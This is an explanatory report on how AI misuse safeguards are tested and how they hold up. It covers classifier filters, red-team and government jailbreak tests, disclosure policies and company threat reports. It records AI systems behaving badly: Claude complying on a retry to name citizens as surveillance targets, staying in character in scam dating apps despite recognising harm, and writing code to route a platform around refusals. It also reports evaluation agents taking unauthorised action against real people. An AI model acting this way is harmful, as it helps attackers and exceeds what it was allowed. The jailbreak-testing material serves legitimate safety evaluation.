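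But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and hardly anyone would use a product like that. The result showed that a filter could be very hard to beat if its developer ignored how many ordinary requests it blocked.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These results are for the new version, not the earlier system that had withstood 3,000 hours of human attack.

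The 86% figure also depends heavily on the set of attacks. Sharma and colleagues separately replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts from the earlier exercise. About 14% succeeded against a Claude model with refusal training but no filters, about 16% against a model with neither, and 0.5% when both filters were in place. The rates without filters were probably low because many testers, trying to get past the filters, had altered the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful. For the computer-generated set behind the 86% figure, Anthropic had removed prompts that did not work on an unprotected model.

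In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filter had stopped over 95% of prepared attacks, but people who could adapt their attacks got past it within a week, after a lot of work.

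*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved the design. Anthropic first replaced the separate filter on requests with one that checks the request and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then cut the cost by splitting the work into two stages, much like those of Fable 5.1's cyber filter. The first stage began as a small separate filter, but in the final version it is a detector that reads internal activity the model computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

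The table compares the four designs. A "serious break" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Test queries | Serious breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
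| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with internal detector | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The extra computing required has clearly fallen, and Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the original design's rate of breaks, 198,000 queries would have produced about four, and if breaks happen independently, there would still be roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The results don't show that the final version is more robust than the plain two-stage design, because fewer than two breaks would be expected at that design's rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds.

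Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87% between the two generations, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In the newer paper's own comparison, the original design's refusal rate was 0.073%, which would make the fall about 32%. Both starting rates are low enough for a commercial product, but the 87% figure overstates how much the new design contributed.

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. This kind of result depends heavily on who is trying. According to a footnote in the paper, the paid testers had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the plain two-stage design, but experts outside that programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

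Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that one automated attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 prohibited biology requests past the classifier Anthropic was then using. The team works at Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to make the classifier look weak. Getting past the classifier does not ensure a useful answer, but the result makes it hard to treat 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak as a lasting guarantee.

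### The cost to legitimate users

A developer can make almost any filter catch more malicious requests by lowering the score at which it blocks an exchange, but the filter will then also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's first prototype did.

Because malicious requests are rare, even a small rate of false refusals can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

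- It flags 95 malicious requests and misses five.
- It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 innocent requests.
- Of about 5,100 flags in total, fewer than 2% are malicious.

If the developer only blocks the flagged requests, about 5,000 people have to rephrase a question or look elsewhere. That may be acceptable for preventing a biological attack, but it's harder to justify for stopping people from writing rude poems. If the developer bans every flagged account, over 98% of the people it bans will probably be innocent. A flag is therefore much better as a reason for a closer look than as proof of misuse.

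Lowering the false-flag rate to 0.05% would cut the number of innocent requests flagged to about 500, and about one in six flagged requests would be malicious. A two-stage design is one way to reach that rate, because the first stage can flag thousands of innocent exchanges without anyone noticing, as long as the second stage clears most of them.

A safeguard that catches 95% of malicious requests may also stop far fewer than 95% of malicious people, because each person can try repeatedly. If ten fraudsters each make ten requests, and each request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, about four of the fraudsters will succeed at least once.

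An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and the whole 0.38-point increase fell on them, the filter would refuse an additional 38% of chemistry conversations. The real effect was probably much milder, but a chemistry teacher deciding whether to use the product would need the rate for chemistry. Developers could report it alongside the average with little extra work.

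### What laboratory tests leave out

Most laboratory tests count an answer as harmful if it looks like what an unprotected model would say, and they rarely establish whether someone could use it. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that jailbreaks which got past refusal training also tended to make the model less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) confirmed this by training models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then jailbreaking them. Cunningham and colleagues also found large losses on a set of difficult science questions, where one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and another cut it to 49%.

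This was somewhat reassuring, because a would-be poisoner who gets a garbled recipe may not be able to tell which parts are wrong. But jailbreaks seem to degrade answers less as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice tests that mostly concerned biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had plenty of time to reason. The automated attack that evaded the classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making their best models much less useful. Newer models are probably affected even less.

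The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss was 40% in a preliminary experiment that used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent. A jailbreak may therefore reduce performance more on long practical projects than on short questions. Multiple-choice scores don't measure whether a person could carry out the model's instructions, which depends partly on equipment, materials and practical skill.

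Testers also differ from real attackers in ways that can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. In Anthropic's public challenge, a program told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find that out. In the earlier exercise, participants could collect payment once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to seek more detail. A state or a wealthy criminal group might spend more than $15,000 on breaking a safeguard and would not report what it found. Most attackers are presumably less skilled than the people who enter such competitions, but they can copy a jailbreak from someone more skilled.

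A test can also miss faults in how a developer has installed a filter. One report in the first exercise seemed to be a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that the filter had worked, but a programming error let the system release a little more text after the filter had signaled it to stop. An attacker could exploit either kind of fault, so the paper recommends testing the whole system.

Account bans are probably the most important safeguard that these tests leave out. Most laboratory testers can fail hundreds of times without losing access. Anthropic also kept the filters unchanged throughout its public challenge so that people could keep attacking the same system. A success rate that depends on hundreds of tries may therefore overstate the danger from a hosted model if the developer watches for repeated failures.

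*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to take bans into account. Each red-teamer tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of answers obtained against the hours spent. The developer then adjusts these curves for safeguards it has tested separately, including bans, and extends them to estimate what attackers could achieve with more time. The curves are more informative than a single percentage because they distinguish a filter that fails after 30 minutes from one that fails after 30 hours. But the adjustment requires estimates of how quickly the developer bans attackers and how easily they can open new accounts, which a laboratory test with unlimited access doesn't provide.

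## Tests by government institutes and independent evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures safeguards by the hours of effort needed to beat them, and it tests commercial systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), an expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading model and more than seven hours for another.

AISI evaluated more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. To test safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's policies. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they attacked. AISI doesn't say how many systems that was. The number may be well below 30, because much of its work measures capabilities instead. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

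### What the 40-fold increase covers

The roughly 40-fold increase, from ten minutes to seven hours, comes from comparing two models released six months apart. AISI does not name the models or their developers. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

The first tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the second had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar one. But a novice who can copy a published jailbreak doesn't need to develop one, so the second model's advantage also depends on how quickly its developer finds and blocks public jailbreaks.

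*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government announcement that accompanied the findings, describes the same result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That description is too broad because it leaves out that the result was for biological misuse. AISI also compared two recent models on biological misuse and found that their safeguards took experts very different amounts of time to break. Some of the 40-fold gap could therefore reflect a difference between two companies rather than progress over six months, but outsiders can't tell because the models aren't named.

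Even so, safeguards probably improved. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

### Uneven protection

Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some of the recent systems AISI tested, while other systems resisted specialists for many hours. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its systems it protects best. A buyer therefore can't assume that a company's best results apply to all its products.

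Protection also varied by subject within a single model. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, and AISI's testers got direct answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak. One reason is that a developer may build a filter for one subject and rely on refusal training for the others. Another is that some kinds of misuse resemble few legitimate requests, so a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. A fraudster's letter from a fake bank is harder to filter strictly because real banks routinely send letters.

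As expected, evaluators broke the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly. More surprisingly, the safeguards on some hosted models, and on some subjects, were about as easy to break. Hosting protects a model only if the developer uses the safeguards that hosting makes possible.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097).

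AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give others time to prepare before a dangerous ability appears in a poorly protected model. That will happen eventually, because the cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall. In cybersecurity, the time gained may be quite short, since the best open-weight models are only months behind.

In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate this work, hours of expert labour become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, and testers will also need to report the computing power and number of queries used. AISI developed a way to measure how much models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This would help fill a gap left by system cards, although it does not measure how strong the safeguards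 are.

### GPT-5.5: "strongest" safeguards and a six-hour jailbreak

Both the developer's account and a named tester's result are public for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model as having "our strongest set of safeguards to date". On difficult requests drawn from real use, the model avoided prohibited answers 99.3% of the time for non-violent illicit behaviour and 97.9% for violent illicit behaviour. OpenAI also tested it against simulated attackers who could adapt over a conversation.

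AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on all the test's malicious cyber requests, which OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps.

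Both accounts can be true, because "strongest to date" only compares GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's earlier models, and the percentages come from requests that nobody was adapting to get past the safeguards. But someone who had read only the card's percentages would probably have expected a complete break to take much longer than a working day.

The result was harder to dispute because the test used OpenAI's own requests, which the company had already classed as malicious. OpenAI could not reply, as Anthropic did over Fable 5.1, that its policy allowed the model to help. A developer that chooses the requests may pick ones its safeguards handle well, but that did not weaken this result, because the jailbreak worked on every request.

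OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The updates may have fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The only independent result available to the public is for the earlier version, so readers must rely on OpenAI's own account of the later one.

Six hours also looks short compared with the 74 hours a contractor later spent testing Fable 5.1's cyber filters without finding a universal jailbreak. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's filters are better, because the two teams may have differed in skill, tools and access. In a fair comparison, the same testers would spend the same amount of time on both models.

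### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names developers when it evaluates Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate of detailed harmful answers at 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the US models.

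CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so these figures apply to a downloaded copy and not to DeepSeek's app, which might have had additional filters. The 8% also comes from tests with known jailbreaks, and AISI's experience suggests that specialists with a few hours to adapt would have done much better against the US models too.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This political involvement is a reason to look closely at the choice of tests, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for small choices of method to explain. Other laboratories can also check the result by downloading the DeepSeek weights and trying their own requests.

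Later results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI sent the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, first in plain words and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests in both cases, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

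But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten agentic exploit-development tasks with no openly malicious framing. Each task could run to 300 messages. A criminal could therefore get a lot of help by leaving out any mention of malicious intent. Defenders sometimes need to write exploits too, so refusing all such work would hinder them.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail, but not for correctness.

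In these safeguard tests, the US models ran with the same filters the public gets, while GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would for someone who downloaded it. This is a fair comparison of what a user can obtain from each, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the refusal training. CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse because it did not alter the weights.

Z.ai reported coding results for GLM-5.2 and described it as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. According to CAISI, the company reported no benchmark results for safeguards, cyber capabilities or resistance to attacks that hijack an agent. CAISI supplied information that Z.ai had not published, some of it favorable to the model, whereas the outside test of GPT-5.5 qualified what that model's developer had published.

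The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the same month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how the model would perform against a well-run company.

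The assessment has no comparable safeguard result for US models because the institutes tested the hosted ones with filters off, to measure the models' full abilities. Its capability scores therefore don't show which products are safer.

### Who grants access

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but testers depend on the developer for other kinds of access. The access arrangements differed a good deal among the tests above.

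| Test | Access | Safeguards during the test | Developer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, ten-minute and seven-hour tests | Partnership with companies | The companies' own | No |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5 | Cooperation with OpenAI | OpenAI's, before its final updates | Yes |
| CAISI, DeepSeek models | Downloaded weights | Only those inside the model | Yes |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | Only those inside the model; US models had public filters | Yes |
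| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Before the planned release of the weights | Kimi K3's own; US models had filters off | Yes |

AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. Until the end of 2025, AISI had mostly shared its results with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and it lets them fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. It also removes the commercial penalty for poor safeguards. The developer of the ten-minute model lost no customers over that result, because customers never learned which model it was.

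In the United States, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models before release, sometimes in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026). *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details. An executive order in June asks developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The government had earlier considered 90 days. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence or approval, although Mondaq suggests that companies may find it hard to decline.

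Thirty days is plenty of time to find a jailbreak if six hours can be enough. It leaves less margin for repairing the safeguards and retesting them, the step AISI could not complete for GPT-5.5.

The full terms of the White House's framework for testing AI models are secret. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only companies that might take part would see them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access and whether they might include foreign governments. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act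 and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

The good reasons for keeping test questions and successful attacks secret hardly apply to the rules on how long testers have, whether they can switch the filters off and who may publish the results. A customer who doesn't know those rules learns very little from a statement that the government tested a model before release.

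Testers also have to keep control of the models developers give them. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened its security. Developers could reasonably ask testers for such precautions before giving them a model with its filters off.

### Who decides what the public learns

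In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and published accounts that named both models. The US government has since become less open about American models. In June, it reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*).

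By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the government had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

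The same story's claim that the centre "stopped publishing its research" goes too far. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both appeared after the reported order, and NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harm. The centre does seem to have stopped publishing reports centred on leading American models, whose results now appear only as comparisons in the assessments of Chinese models. American businesses therefore have no equivalent government reports on the American models they probably use.

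### Standards for evaluators and the reporting of flaws

Private evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum has established a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

The non-profit evaluator Transluce adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and makes it public within 60 days. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other companies if the flaw might affect their models.

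The definition of a security vulnerability is narrow, covering only universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in cyber or biological safeguards. Most other problems with safeguards count as "behavioral flaws", including those involving extremism or the grooming of children. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws before publishing, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the company is likely to make it, and whether the public would be safer knowing at once. This approach makes sense for a parent choosing a chatbot, who benefits from an early warning that would be of little use to an attacker.

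Disclosure rules borrowed from computer security are meant for flaws that can be fixed, so they do not suit jailbreaks well. Transluce therefore withholds details that would mostly help malicious people, especially when no fix is possible, as with open-weight models. It may also hold back some of its attack prompts so that it can later check whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the published examples.

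A larger exception concerns confidentiality agreements. Transluce accepts that a developer may offer special access on terms that prevent Transluce from following its own policy. Evaluators may therefore have to choose between a deeper test that they may not be free to report and a shallower one that they can publish in full.

Bug bounties are open to more people and can alert a developer to jailbreaks already spreading online. But the developer usually sets the scope, the payment and the definition of success. A programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report narrower ones, even those that would be enough for a fraudster.

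Researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation take more risk. To find out whether it will help with a crime, they have to ask it to, which can break the usage policy. The developer might then close their accounts or sue them. A "safe harbour" is a developer's promise not to take such action against people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. To be useful, it needs to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because researchers who lose access can't finish their work. The promise binds only the developer, not prosecutors or other companies that host the model.

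Transluce gives developers an incentive to make this promise. If a company has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers, Transluce may publish a flaw in the company's safeguards without notifying it first.

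## Records of real misuse

Developers of hosted models see real attackers, whom testers can only imitate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe some of these attackers in their threat reports. The reports show how safeguards perform against criminals and governments, but not how often the safeguards fail.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They include nine influence operations, six cases of weapons work, five of biological research and one of fraud, as well as hacking, surveillance and attempts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Fraud is surely more common than rocket design, so the number of cases in each category doesn't show how often that kind of misuse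 happens.

OpenAI also reports by case. It published a collection of case studies in February, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), and has since issued shorter reports on one or two operations at a time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has a wider scope. It draws on Google's research and on investigations by its incident-response business, Mandiant, as well as on what Google sees in Gemini, so some of the misuse it covers may have nothing to do with Gemini's safeguards.

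The number of banned accounts doesn't measure how many people misused a model or how much harm they did. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, while Anthropic attributes more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to a single campaign by Alibaba to copy Claude's reasoning. A consultant in Mali with one subscription used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. A French-speaking hacker worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the accounts behind that traffic belonged to victims.

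Developers publish case studies of misuse more often than totals. Anthropic's analysis of cyber misuse covers 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but these may not be all the accounts it banned for hacking in that period. In its July report on a scam network, OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it closed. Some developers disclose much less, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, the four that earned no points in the 2025 transparency index for what they report after release.

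### How far people got

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds misuse through its detection tools, its enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. The cases below vary widely in their starting points and outcomes.

| Case | Company | What exposed it | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam network in Cambodia | OpenAI | Tip from WhatsApp | Contact with perhaps hundreds of targets; losses unknown |
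| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Tip from outside investigators | Daily radio broadcasts |
| Guided rockets in Yemen | Anthropic | Internal investigation | One test firing, which apparently failed |
| Virus research through a reseller | Anthropic | Biology filter | First requests blocked; operator back within days of a ban |
| Planned mass attack with a new software exploit | Google | Google's own discovery | Possibly stopped before the attack |

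OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network whose members used ChatGPT to write to victims, invent dating profiles and forge documents. OpenAI estimated the number of targets from the scammers' messages, some of which mentioned people losing thousands of dollars, but it could not verify the losses. The investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, so OpenAI's own monitoring had apparently not been enough to start one.

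Anthropic grades the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. It put the radio campaign in Category Four. A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites got only Category Two, despite publishing at least 8,913 articles, because hardly anyone outside the network seemed to read them. Anthropic considers such limited reach typical. It often sees an operation while people are still building it, before there are any posts for a social network to find.

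Two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, were more successful. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that an Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the group had been placing them for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it. In the other operation, Russians used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents about Latin American affairs, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, its first at that level. However, the operators had mostly used ChatGPT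 to write reports to their superiors, so the operation's wide reach doesn't show how much the model helped.

A ban can also come too late to stop the misuse. Anthropic closed the Malian consultant's account, but this did not affect the surveillance platform, which runs on local computers with a different model. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

### When refusing most requests is not enough

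Anthropic's report describes an Iranian user who asked Claude for help with software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. The user still obtained a program that records keystrokes and takes screenshots, even though a 90% refusal rate would be respectable on a fixed test.

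In a similar case linked to Chinese security services, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest. When the user tried again, it complied and named ten private citizens as targets for state "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

Refusals played little part in the fraud case, and a higher refusal rate on requests for fraudulent letters would not have protected the victims. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human, and in two weeks in April 2026 the apps' invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed how the company made its money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning,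 for example when someone disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

Apart from one attempt to copy their abilities, none of the cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because Fable launched only in June and was unavailable for part of that month, and because Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The exception is stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that staff at Z.ai tried to harvest Fable's answers on cybersecurity to train their own model. They gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American one, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in telling this story. But if the account is accurate, Fable's safeguards deterred skilled people with a strong motive, though they got at least part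 of what they wanted from the other models.

### One case from blocked request to publication

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work would take place at a military institute.

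The filter had blocked every exchange connected with the request, which would usually count as a success. Anthropic still investigated because of the request's subject and military connection. It traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a service that did not retain customers' data, which hid their questions. Anthropic's account begins with the blocked request, so readers do not learn how long the platform had been running or what its customers had already obtained.

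By the end of May, Anthropic had banned the accounts it could link to the platform, worked with partners to shut down the networks that gave it access, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, which now sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit papers from the chikungunya project, which had evidently gone beyond a funding proposal.

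Anthropic published the case in September, about four months after the first ban, and was still banning accounts as it found them at the time. It did not name the country or the institution, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

How to count this case is a matter of judgement. The filter worked, but the ban failed within days, and Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to help with the later editing. In enforcement statistics, the case would probably appear only as a number of banned accounts. In another biology case, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic considers this a partial success because the weaker models could offer little more than clerical help, and that assessment seems fair.

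### The missing denominator

Readers can't calculate a failure rate from threat reports, because the reports include only some of the failures and don't give the number of attempts.

If *N* people misuse a model and the company catches a share *d* of them, it bans *dN* people. Outsiders who see only the number of bans cannot work out *d* or *N*. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have 1,000 fraudsters among their customers, and in one year Alder bans 800 of them and Birch bans 100. Alder's threat report looks more alarming, but only 200 fraudsters are still using its model, compared with 900 at Birch. Outsiders would see the same number of bans if each company caught half its fraudsters and Alder had 1,600 to Birch's 200.

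A ban also doesn't show whether the safeguards failed. Perhaps Alder's filter stopped 600 of the 800 people it caught before they got anything useful, while the other 200 had already sent their letters from a fake bank. The failure rate among the people Alder caught is then 25%. If the 200 it never noticed also all succeeded, the true rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Caught cases are likely to understate the failure rate whenever the people who get past the filter are also better at avoiding detection.

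Trends in misuse are just as hard to judge. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers as "increasingly integrating" AI into their work, and by May it described use on an "industrial scale". Misuse probably grew, since the models improved and became cheaper, but a company that hires more investigators will also find more misuse to report.

Companies could estimate how much misuse they miss. Suppose WhatsApp independently identifies 50 of Alder's fraudsters, and Alder finds that it had already banned 40 of them. This suggests that Alder catches about 80%, and that its 800 bans came from a total of about 1,000 fraudsters. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Alder's estimate of the total would be too low if the fraudsters WhatsApp notices are also the ones Alder finds easiest to catch. A company could also have staff pose as fraudsters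 on the live service and count how many it bans, although staff may not behave much like real criminals.

One search by Anthropic comes closer to giving a rate of misuse than its selected cases do. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group, Anthropic could repeat it and compare the results. However, it covered only users Anthropic could connect to those institutions, and the people with the most to hide would have taken the most care to conceal that connection.

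Even a perfect count by one company would miss misuse of other companies' models. OpenAI observed in February that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. Adding up the companies' reports would count some operations twice. When one company blocks a request, the user may also turn to a competitor, as happened with the chikungunya platform.

### A classifier with a published miss rate

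A developer can calculate what share of harmful examples a safeguard catches by testing it on examples that people have already labelled. In November 2026, OpenAI published a card with such results for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Companies and investigators have long used digital fingerprints to recognise known images. A classifier is meant to find images that have not been identified before, so that platforms can block them and investigators can decide which reports to review first.

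Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on a handful of classifiers to detect images of child abuse, and that the makers of these classifiers disclose almost nothing about how well they work. OpenAI trained and tested its own classifier on restricted data from past cases, in partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. Its model card gives details of the trade-off between recall (the share of abuse images that the classifier flags) and precision (the share of flagged images that show abuse). Organisations can use these details to decide how sensitive to make the classifier and when a person should check the result.

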